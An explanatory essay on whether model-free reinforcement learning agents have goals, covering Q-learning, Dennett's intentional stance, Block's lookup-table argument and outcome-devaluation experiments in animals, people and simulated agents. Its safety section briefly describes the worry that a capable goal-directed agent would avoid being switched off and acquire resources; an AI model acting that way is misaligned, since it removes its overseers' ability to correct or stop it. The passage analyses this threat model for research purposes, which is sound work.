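# Whether model-free reinforcement learning agents have goals, and what treating them as if they did adds to safety analysis

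## What a model-free agent is, and what the intentional stance is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from numerical feedback. The agent acts in an environment (a board game, a simulated robot body, a market), receives a number after each action, and gradually learns to act in ways that increase the total. A model-free agent learns by trial and error, without using a model that predicts what actions will cause. Such agents can behave so capably that the people who build them slip into saying that the agent "wants" the prize or "is trying" to reach the exit.

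Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether model-free agents ever literally have goals, and about whether describing them as if they did helps anyone predict what they will do. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know how these agents learn. They also need to know the best-known theory of when it is right to credit something with beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed from 1971 on.

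### How the agent learns

At any moment the environment is in some state, such as an arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The designer chooses the reward function, which is outside the agent. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A policy can be a table in small problems but is usually a neural network in large ones.

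Training aims at a high total of reward over time, and most methods discount rewards that come late. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total that counts is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 on the third step is worth 0.81 now. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. For an agent with correct action values, acting well is easy. It compares the numbers for the actions available in its present state and takes the action with the largest. It need not look ahead, because each number already sums up what tends to follow.

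Q-learning is a standard model-free method for finding those numbers. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, the training program changes one value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The error, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the program corrects in each update.

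For example, suppose an agent walks a corridor of three cells, where a step right from cell 2 into cell 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step earns 0. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. On the first walk from cell 1 to cell 3, only the last step changes a value, raising the value of "right" in cell 2 to 0.5. On the second walk, the step out of cell 1 still earns nothing, but it leads to a cell whose best action now has a value of 0.5, so the value of "right" in cell 1 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. After many walks, the value of "right" settles near 1 in cell 2 and 0.9 in cell 1. The finished table contains a few such values, but no record that a step right from cell 1 leads to cell 2 or that the reward was in cell 3.

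Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the parameters of the policy network, π(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s, and G for the discounted reward that followed the action. The basic update is

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the probability of a in s most steeply. In plain words: make whatever the agent just did more likely, in proportion to how much reward came afterwards. Practical versions subtract an average from G, so that actions with worse-than-average results become less likely.

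Neither of these rules contains a general statement of what actions lead to. Q-learning uses the next state, but only the one that actually occurred. Both rules use reward to update the agent, not to choose its actions, so once training ends and the policy is frozen, the designer can switch off the reward without changing how the agent acts.

A model-based agent, by contrast, has a model of the environment and chooses actions by working out what they would lead to. In the corridor, it would store the facts missing from the Q-table (moving right from 1 leads to 2, moving right from 2 leads to 3, arriving in 3 gives a reward of 1) and chain them together. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) note that some agents learn such a model, while others receive a perfect one from their programmers, such as the rules of a game. They add that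 the planning is often a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations and compares their outcomes. Model-free training spares the engineer the work of modelling, but it is worthwhile only where experience is easy to collect. Hybrids have existed for decades, and Ashton and Franklin think the distinction between the two is becoming less clear.

### "Model-free" is about training, "reactive" is about the result

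An agent trained without a model may still be able to consider the future, so the lack of a model in training is not enough to show that the agent has no goals in any serious sense.

"Model-free" describes how a policy was trained, while "reactive" describes what the finished policy computes. A reactive policy goes from the current observation to an action without comparing possible futures. The corridor table is both model-free and reactive, but a reactive policy can also come from model-based methods. For example, an engineer could plan a route through the corridor with a complete map, write down the best action for each cell, and throw the map away. As Ashton and Franklin observe, model-free and model-based learning both end in a policy function.

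The opposite case is a large network, or one with a memory, that could earn more reward by doing something like comparing possible futures before it acts. Neither update rule prevents the network from learning to do this, because both adjust its outputs according to the reward that follows, however it computes them. Whether model-free training ever produces planning is therefore a factual question about trained networks, which researchers have tried to settle by examining what those networks compute.

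Ashton and Franklin say that a trained agent chooses by looking up an action, without reflection, and they compare this to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's label for fast, intuitive thinking. The description is exact for an agent that uses a table, but not necessarily for one that uses a neural network. A frozen policy is a fixed function from observations to actions (or to probabilities over them), but a fixed function need not be simple or work by lookup. For example, a chess program that searches a million continuations to a set depth before every move is also a fixed function.

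### Dennett's three stances

If the training method does not determine whether an agent has goals, perhaps its behaviour does. Dennett reached roughly this view by thinking about prediction.

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. The player can take one of three stances. The first is the physical stance, in which the player calculates the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but impractical except in easy cases, such as predicting that an unplugged machine will do nothing. The second is the design stance, in which the player ignores the hardware, studies the program, and assumes that every part performs its function. People predict alarm clocks this way without knowing whether they run on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the machine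 breaks. Dennett thought it was also impractical for the best chess programs of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

The remaining option, the intentional stance, is to work out the best move given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the machine's information about the board, and to expect the machine to make it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the general method. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The predictions are often coarse but can still be very useful. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and the stance narrows the prediction to those.

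The intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. In 1971 Dennett used "rationality" to mean only optimal design relative to a goal and a set of constraints. We start with a high estimate of the system's rationality and lower it as the system makes mistakes. Without some such assumption the stance yields no predictions, because a system with any given beliefs and desires might still do something stupid. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict that it will go toward the cheese without knowing how it was raised or what goes on in its brain.

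Dennett admits that this reasoning is circular. An observer infers the mouse's desires from its behaviour by assuming certain beliefs, and infers its beliefs from the same behaviour by assuming certain desires. A mouse that walked up to the cat might have mistaken the cat for something else, or might have had a very odd desire. For living things, Dennett avoids the circularity by appealing to natural selection, which gives a reason to expect that animals pursue what they need to survive and breed, and do so fairly well. A trained agent has no comparable needs, but its training history gives some reason to expect near-optimal behaviour with respect to reward in situations like those of training. Outside those situations, the assumption that the agent is rational needs some other support.

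The intentional stance applies only where it yields predictions that no other practical method yields, as it does with people, animals and complicated computers. Dennett's own test case is the lectern in a lecture hall. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there, and one would correctly predict that it stays put. But one could already predict that without attributing beliefs and desires to it.

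One can say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett is willing to describe it this way, but he points out how little the description attributes to the device. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its states concern heat. Suppose an engineer adds more ways of learning the temperature, such as an eye that detects shivering occupants, and more ways of acting on it, such as buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes the interpretation of its inner states more definite. Dennett holds that real belief doesn't begin at any particular point, and that a thermostat and a human being differ only in degree, though enormously.

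*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contains a stricter test, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. The statement that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food does cover them, so it gives an observer information that the physiology leaves out. The paper raises the condition in connection with thermostats. One mechanism, a sensor joined to a switch, accounts for everything a simple thermostat does. To apply the condition to a learned policy, we can ask whether the agent reaches the same result by different routes and from different starting points, or whether one simple rule, such as "go right", covers every case.

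### Is it true, or only useful?

Dennett's view on whether intentional systems really have beliefs and desires changed over the years. In 1971 he said that his definition did not imply that they do, only that one can predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. The choice of stance was pragmatic, and the same person could take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. By 1981 he claimed that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one.

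An obvious objection is that this makes belief depend on the observer. An engineer who understands the thermostat can explain it without beliefs and desires, and a Martian physicist able to predict human beings particle by particle might do the same with us. From the Martian's point of view, people would then seem not to be believers. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian can predict the exact movements of the stockbroker's fingers on the dial, but indefinitely many other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who does not see this has missed a real pattern. So although people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, whether it works once adopted is an objective fact.

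In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it point by point, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, sending a frame of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few errors, a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". A pattern can therefore be real even if it is noisy. An observer may sensibly prefer a simple description with many errors to a complicated one with few, as physicists do when they use Newton's mechanics in place of Einstein's.

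His larger example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. One could in principle build a universal computer out of moving shapes on such a grid and have it play chess. To predict what the grid will do, an observer could calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or could work out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the chess program may be poor or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less computation. Researchers have since turned the idea into formal measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour.

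Dennett distinguishes the pattern in behaviour, which he considers beyond serious doubt in humans, from a second pattern that might lie behind it, in which structures in the brain match beliefs and desires one by one, like sentences in a language of thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the second pattern exists. In 1981 Dennett thought that some diluted version of Fodor's hypothesis would probably prove correct, but he denied that it had to be. Ten years later he wrote that a system can follow a rule without representing it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

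In *True Believers*, Dennett considers how a Skinnerian behaviourist would explain the success of the intentional stance. On this theory, saying that someone wants ice cream is shorthand for a long history in which eating ice cream reinforced the behaviour that led to it. Dennett does not refute this, but replies that even if it were true, it would explain very little about how the internal machinery regulates the resulting tendencies. Similarly, an engineer can know every reward a model-free agent received in training and still not know what its network computes.

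### Block's lookup table

The main objection to treating behaviour as decisive comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave exactly alike in every actual or possible situation even though only one was intelligent.

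Block argues against the view that being intelligent, at least in conversation, is being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He points out that the usual arguments against behaviourism do not defeat this view. An actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, but a system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it.

As a counterexample, Block imagines a machine in which programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time the human judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line, until the hour is up. It can carry on any conversation, but all it does is find matching strings. Any intelligence here belongs to the programmers. An observer who adopted the intentional stance would still predict the machine's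 replies very well.

*True Believers* does not mention Block, but Dennett's point there about combinatorial explosion can be used to reply to him. Adding ten per cent to the number of inputs a system must handle, or the words it must recognise, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Human brains are finite, compact and quick, so they must work in some more efficient way. With a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are 10³⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them made sense, Block's table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so any real system that converses well for an hour does not do it by lookup.

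I don't think this reply addresses Block's claim, which is about what intelligence is. A machine can be a counterexample to a definition even if it is impossible to build.

 What it does establish is that good behaviour across a very large range of situations is strong evidence against a table.

The argument applies directly to reinforcement learning, because some agents really do use lookup tables. A Q-table for a small maze is a miniature version of Block's machine, filled in by training instead of by a programmer. In small environments, then, purposeful-looking behaviour is no evidence of anything beyond stored numbers. In large environments, a table can become impossible. A screen of 900 black or white dots, the size of Dennett's frames, allows more than 10²⁷⁰ pictures, too many for any table to list. A network that acts well on new pictures must exploit some regularity in them, so it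 is not doing pure lookup, but it might either plan or rely on a large number of shallow rules of thumb.

### Three senses of "goal"

Much of the disagreement about model-free agents comes from people using one word for three things.

In the first sense of "goal", which is the usual one in reinforcement learning, the goal is the reward that the designer chose. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the standard picture, in which a reward function represents the agent's goal and the agent's task is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. They add that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that the whole function induces, and that some preferences cannot be expressed this way. Suppose that an environment has two states, each with the actions "left" and "right", and that the designer will accept "always left" or "always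 right" but no mixture. No reward that depends only on the latest experience ranks both acceptable policies above both mixtures. If the two acceptable policies are equally good and the best available, each action is as good as the other in each state, so the mixtures do just as well. If one of them falls short of the best, changing its action in one of the states gives a mixture that does at least as well. Abel and Ho report a general theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some set of acceptable policies that no such reward can pick out. A goal in this first sense may therefore fail to capture what the designer wanted.

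A goal can also be the outcome around which an agent's behaviour is organised. The intentional stance attributes goals in this sense. They depend on what the agent brings about across different starting points and obstacles, and require no particular internal mechanism.

Finally, a goal can be an internal representation that guides action. Abel and Ho use this sense when they say that goals combine with one another and with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and avoid injury will build up her practice runs slowly, and if she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Abel and Ho contrast these goals with habits, which may persist when they no longer serve any purpose.

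Someone who says that the agent in the corridor "has the goal of reaching cell 3" may be right in the first two senses and wrong in the third. The designer's goal was for the agent to reach cell 3. The agent's behaviour is organised around reaching cell 3, or around moving right, which amounts to the same thing in that corridor. But the table contains only a value for each action in each cell, with no representation of a goal.

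### Why safety researchers ask

The three senses support different predictions, which is the main reason people concerned with AI safety care about the question. One familiar worry is that a capable agent with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help with most other things. That reasoning assumes the agent can work out what would serve its goal in circumstances it has not met before. The corridor table cannot do this, so the reasoning does not apply to it, however reliably the table leads to cell 3. Knowing the designer's reward does not show which sense applies either, because training selects policies for the reward they earned, and a policy can earn reward without representing it.

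*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises Dennett's *True Believers* in detail to try to clear up confusion about agency and goals in discussions of AI alignment. Dennett's account helps by explaining why claims about a machine's goals can be objective even if no sentence inside the machine states those goals. It helps less with the cases that worry safety researchers most, which nobody has observed. The stance's success in predicting an agent so far covers only the situations the agent has been in. An engineer needs a further reason to expect the same success in a new situation, which could come from the agent's training, tests under changed conditions, or the workings of the network.

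Whether an algorithm can have intent also matters in law. Ashton and Franklin point out that some wrongs are defined by intent: fraud usually involves an intention to deceive, and competition law often forbids conduct meant to drive rivals out of business. If a trading agent's policy drives rivals out and nobody can say whether an algorithm is capable of intent, a court may have no way to apply the competition rule.

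## The case against: what the agent does when an outcome loses its value

An animal that presses a lever in order to get food should press less once it no longer wants the food. Psychologists test for this with a procedure called outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes an outcome worthless to the learner, then checks, before any further training, whether the learner stops working for it. A simple model-free agent fails the test because it keeps working for the outcome. This is the strongest argument that such agents lack goals, because it concerns how they come to act and so can't be rebutted by showing how capably they behave.

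### Acting on a belief and a desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a condition for explaining an animal's action by its intentions. Experiments must show that the animal acts because it wants some outcome and believes the action causes that outcome, and that the desire and belief combine rationally. They defend the condition against their critics Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

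An experimenter can test for the desire by changing what the outcome is worth, and for the belief by changing what the action causes. In one example of the second test, a pigeon learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and it pecked at the stimulus. The experimenter then arranged for pecking to cancel the food. A bird that pecked because it believed that pecking brings food should stop for good, but this bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Its pecking cancelled the food, so the stimulus stopped signalling food and the pecking died away. Once the bird had stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back.

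Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still get food often enough to keep believing that its approach works. Chicks in a similar experiment reached their food bowl about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the timing doesn't fit this explanation, because the pigeon resumes pecking after the trials on which it held back and got fed, and those trials are evidence against the belief that pecking brings food.

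Dennett used natural selection to justify assuming that animals are roughly rational. Heyes and Dickinson argue that because evolution fits behaviour to an animal's usual surroundings, behaviour will look rational there even if no belief or desire lies behind it. They care whether the individual's own psychological processes are rational, and an experimenter can find that out only where actions no longer have their usual consequences. Similarly, a policy trained to earn reward will tend to look purposeful in the situations it was trained in, whatever goes on inside it.

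### The rats that went off their food

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments on hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets and were also given another food. For some rats, the experimenters then devalued the pellets by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than rats that had received the pellets and the injections separately.

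The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it delivered nothing, a procedure psychologists call testing in extinction. The rats with the aversion pressed less. Withholding the pellets was essential because, if they had arrived, each press would have led to something nasty, and even an animal with no idea what the lever was for would have learned to leave it alone. Without pellets, a rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately: the lever gives pellets, and pellets are disgusting.

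Lecture slides titled *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's 1985 conclusion that knowledge of how the action relates to the goal does seem to control the rat's pressing. They also quote his 2016 recollection that some pressing continued after the outcome was devalued, and that the experimenters attributed it to habit. According to the theory that grew out of these results, a goal-directed process and a habitual process can both drive the same action.

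Later experimenters often use two levers that give pellets of different flavours, and devalue one flavour. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that the second lever rules out the possibility that the rat has merely become less willing to press levers in general. A rat that knows which lever gives which flavour will prefer the lever for the flavour it still likes, while a rat that has only learned that both levers give food will not distinguish between them.

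More training can make an animal insensitive to an outcome's loss of value. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes 13 rats for which the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. After one training session, feeding them their reward beforehand reduced their pressing. After a few more sessions, it no longer did. But practice alone does not always turn actions into habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed less for alcohol if they had first been given free access to it, both after 50 sessions of training and after at least 100. Some individual rats became more sensitive with time and others less.

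Dickinson had already argued in 1985 that the amount of training matters less than what the animal experiences during it. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and gets food at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences getting more food when it presses more. Consistent with this, even brief training produces habits if food depends only loosely on pressing. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit depending on how the animal learned it. So the test classifies individual behaviours rather than dividing animals into those with goals and those without, and the same rat can pass on one lever and fail on another.

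### Cheese and water

A tabular Q-learning agent never passes the devaluation test. In a small maze, for example, the agent can go right from the start into a room with cheese, or left into a room with water. Moving earns no reward. One step later, eating the cheese earns a reward of 1 and drinking the water earns 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learned values at the start are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "right" and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for "left", so the agent goes right.

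Now the experimenter spoils the cheese, so that eating it earns 0. To copy the rat experiment, she repeatedly puts the agent directly into the cheese room until the value of eating there has fallen to almost 0. During this phase the agent never makes the journey from the start. Q-learning changes the value of an action only when the agent takes it, so when she puts the agent back at the start, the table still contains 0.9 for "right" and 0.45 for "left", and the agent goes right.

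This trip does produce an error. The move earns 0 and leads to a room where the best action is worth 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the update is

Q(start, right) ← 0.9 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9] = 0.81

Each further trip lowers the value by another tenth, to 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53, 0.48 and then 0.43. "Left" scores higher only after that last reduction, on the seventh trip. A higher learning rate shortens the delay, but even at a rate of 1 the agent makes one pointless trip, and with a frozen policy it would go right for ever.

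A model-based agent with the same experience has stored that "right" leads to the cheese room and that eating there now earns 0. It calculates a value of 0 for "right" and 0.45 for "left", and goes left the first time.

The argument against goals in model-free agents then runs as follows.

1. An agent does something in order to get an outcome only if it acts from a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for the outcome.
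2. An action with that basis weakens as soon as the agent stops desiring the outcome and knows that it has, without fresh experience of the action.
3. In a table of action values, only taking an action changes its value.
4. So the agent's choice survives the loss of the outcome's value, and the agent was not going right in order to get the cheese.

The agent fails because its table, like the one for the corridor, does not record where actions lead. The same 0.9 could have come from a larger helping of water or from a warm lamp. The agent's preference for one action over another is a little like a desire, but it is a preference for turning right, not for any result of turning right.

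Anyone who thinks an agent can intend an outcome without representing it will reject premise 1. That includes Dennett, and anyone who thinks that reliably reaching the cheese by many routes is enough for having it as a goal. Premise 3 holds for agents that store their values in a table, but it doesn't fully carry over to neural networks. A network uses the same parameters in many states, so learning in the cheese room that the cheese is worthless may also change the value of "right" at the start. That change could come from learned knowledge of where "right" leads, or merely from the two places looking alike. So a change of course after devaluation doesn't by itself show that a network has a plan.

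### Is "goal-directed" just another word for "model-based"?

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan linked psychology and machine learning by matching goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning and habit with model-free learning. This pairing was widely adopted. Akam and colleagues treat the terms as equivalent, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, from 2024, says the prevailing view is that brains learn from reward through a goal-directed, or model-based, system and a habitual one.

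If goal-directed behaviour corresponds exactly to model-based reinforcement learning, one can tell whether an agent has goals by checking whether it uses a model. Adam Shimi raised this possibility for AI safety in the post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, after reading the psychology chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. According to the textbook, habits are controlled by the stimuli that come before them, whereas goal-directed behaviour is controlled by its consequences. Shimi compared this with a definition from the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who calls an agent goal-directed if there is some goal such that one can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. Shah had imagined two tic-tac-toe players that make identical moves, one by searching through the possible continuations and the other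 by looking up each move in a giant table. The one that searches seems more driven by a goal. Shimi saw the same contrast in the textbook's example of a rat that can learn a maze either as a list of action values or as a map.

The match is imperfect even on Shimi's account. A robot that only twitches has no goal by Shah's definition, but calling its twitching a habit is odd, because habits suit the circumstances in which they formed.

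Shah replied under Shimi's post that powerful model-free agents usually seem goal-directed too. His examples were the board-game player AlphaZero without its tree search, and the video-game players OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. He also thought that habit and goal-directedness lie on a smooth spectrum. Even a program that escapes mazes by following the right-hand wall seemed somewhat goal-directed to him, though it is hard to find a model in it.

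The two standards give different answers about the wall-follower. It reaches the exit of many different mazes, so an observer who assumes that it is trying to get out will predict where it ends up. But it would keep following the wall even if the exit became worthless or someone opened a shortcut in the middle of the maze. The game-playing networks' skill shows how far training without a model can go, but Heyes and Dickinson discount this kind of evidence because it comes from the trained game. Showing that the networks have goals in Heyes and Dickinson's sense would require testing how they respond to changes they never trained on, or finding planning in their internal computations.

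The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, whether or not they plan, because they learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on what they encounter next. He distinguishes minimal agency, which he grants to model-free systems, from acting for reasons, which he thinks systems that plan can do. This distinction fits the maze, where both agents act successfully until the cheese goes bad, but only the planner has anything that could serve as its reason for turning right, namely that "right" leads to the cheese. An observer can explain that the model-free agent turns right because doing so led to reward in the past, but the agent itself keeps no record of this.

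Butlin's distinction also makes the argument's conclusion less drastic. A system that fails the devaluation test may still be an agent, and its behaviour may still be organised around an outcome, but it cannot choose an action based on what the action will bring about.

### How a habit can pass for a plan

A devaluation experiment yields little data from each animal, but neuroscientists who want to relate decisions to brain activity need long series of choices. Many therefore use the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues designed to tell planning from habit on every trial. In 2025, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* still used a variant to compare habitual and goal-directed decisions.

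In the original version, the participant first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on the other 30%, while B does the reverse. In each state the participant makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants do better if they keep learning.

Planners and simple model-free learners respond differently when an unlikely transition ends in a reward. Suppose a participant values both states at 0.5, chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward, which raises the value of *b* to 0.75. A planner then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, so it switches to B. A simple model-free learner repeats A because A led to a reward. As in the devaluation test, the value of a result has changed, and only a learner that knows which action usually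 leads to that result can use the change immediately.

Akam and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner on this task and found that planning hardly helps. With the best settings for each, the planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random. They therefore studied a version in which planning helps more. The usual transition happens 80% of the time, and the second state offers no further choice. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap between blocks of trials. In this version the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4%.

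But the new version made the simple learner harder to tell apart from the planner. The standard analysis looks at how often a participant repeats a choice, and there the simple learner now produced the planner's characteristic pattern even though it ignores transitions. This happens because when the learner strongly prefers one action, it is usually the better one, and the better action produces more rewards after usual transitions and more failures after rare ones. The learner then repeats its choice after those events because of the preference it already had. Researchers can correct for this by accounting for whether each choice was the better one.

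The correction does not catch another kind of model-free learner, which the paper calls "reward-as-cue". This learner treats each choice as occurring in one of four situations, according to whether the last trial ended in *a* or *b* and whether it was rewarded. It learns separate action values for each situation by ordinary model-free updates. It ends up with four fixed rules: choose A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and choose B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. If A has just led by the unlikely route to a reward in *b*, this learner switches to B, as a planner would, but without working out where B leads. It doesn't need to revise its values when the better state changes, because the same rules still work. Researchers can distinguish it from a planner because it responds only to the last trial, while earlier trials also influence a planner's choices, with an effect that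 fades gradually.

A more sophisticated learner lacks this weakness. It estimates the probability that *a* is currently the better state, updates that estimate after every trial, and uses a fixed rule to choose an action from it. Akam and colleagues assumed that it had already learned the rule. Over many trials, its choices resembled the planner's, and it received about as much reward. The researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting a mathematical model of each to the full series of choices and comparing the fits. This learner has something like a belief about the world, but the belief concerns which state gives reward, not what its own actions cause, so it does not meet Heyes and Dickinson's condition.

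The task in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* blocks these shortcuts by occasionally swapping the usual transitions. A then leads mostly to *b*, and a fixed rule that chooses the next action from the location of the last reward stops working. A learner that also remembered recent transitions could presumably learn a rule that handles the swaps.

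A Q-table could pass the cheese test in the same way. Suppose the cheese goes bad and recovers many times during training, for long stretches, and that the agent's state includes the taste of the last cheese it ate. The table then has one value for "right" after good cheese and another after bad cheese. Once the agent has learned both, it needs only a single bad taste in the cheese room to go left from the start, with no wasted trips. An experimenter who didn't know how it had been trained would take it for a planner. She could find out that it isn't one by making a change that never occurred in training. If she made the water worth 2 and let the agent learn this only in the water room, the true value of "left" would be 1.8, but the agent would still go right after good cheese.

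Passing the test is therefore evidence of planning only if the change is new to the learner. An experimenter can be fairly confident of that with a laboratory rat, but much less confident with a network that has trained on an enormous variety of situations.

### How a plan can pass for a habit

A failure to adjust can mislead too. Heyes and Dickinson admit that when behaviour does not change, either it was not intentional or the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. Dickinson and Dawson found that when rats working for sugar solution become thirsty instead of hungry, they adjust only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would conclude that rats without that experience had no goal, when they had never learned what the solution was worth to a thirsty animal.

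Research on people has run into a similar difficulty. Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two foods, then let them eat one of the foods until they were sick of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that food, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing. Three later studies did not reproduce this effect of extra training. In two of them, most participants kept responding however long they had trained, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits within a day.

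Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for later. So the team used money instead, and devalued an outcome by making it incur a charge for the participant. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training had no effect on habitual responding, and about two-thirds of the students clearly adjusted their behaviour. Students tended to adjust less if the devaluation had worked less well for them (a correlation of 0.32). The corresponding correlations in the two earlier data sets were 0.20 and 0.28.

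Those correlations are modest, and the team had not planned the reanalysis of the older data, so some of the persistent participants may have been acting from habit. A slow test can miss habits because people can override them when given time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which long practice produced more habitual errors, but only when participants had to respond quickly. Still, researchers cannot infer a habit from persistence without checking that the outcome has lost its value for each participant.

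### Devaluing an outcome for a trained policy

That check is harder than it looks for an artificial agent. In the maze case, the experimenter devalued the cheese by changing the reward, which worked because the agent was still learning. If a designer trains a robot to fetch cheese, freezes its policy and then decides that cheese is worth nothing, the robot will keep fetching it, but so would a planner whose fixed goal was to get cheese. The designer has changed only her own goal, so the robot's persistence isn't evidence for or against it having one.

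A better test is to leave the final outcome unchanged and make a step on the way to it useless, in a way the policy can observe. Suppose the robot has learned to pick up a key, unlock a door and take the cheese behind it. The experimenter props the door open where the robot can see it. If the robot treated the key as an instrumental goal, something to get for the sake of the cheese, it should walk past the key. If training merely attached a high value to picking up keys, the robot will stop for the key anyway. The experimenter would also have to make sure the robot had never met an open door in training, because otherwise it might have learned a separate rule for open doors, as the reward-as-cue learner did for its four situations.

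The result would matter in practice. If the robot walks past the key, it can drop a means that no longer serves its goal, and it may also be able to find new means. People worry about capable agents acquiring resources because of that second ability. There is less cause for that worry if the robot stops for the key, but it would keep collecting keys long after they stopped opening anything.

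## The case for: intention without planning

People also repeat actions that are no longer useful. Someone whose hall light failed yesterday may come home and flick the switch without planning to, even though she knows the bulb is dead. Yet most people would say that she flicked it intentionally, to get light. If a habit like hers can be intentional, the lack of a plan does not settle whether a model-free agent can have intentions. Ashton and Franklin argue from such habits that it can, though with a large qualification.

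### Acting on purpose without deliberating

Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who denied that people deliberate every time they act intentionally. They also cite Markus Schlosser, who argues that an action can be intentional if an intention starts and guides it and the person could bring that intention to mind. They also use the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition, in which a familiar situation reminds someone what to do. They say a trained policy works the same way because the state is the cue and the policy supplies the action.

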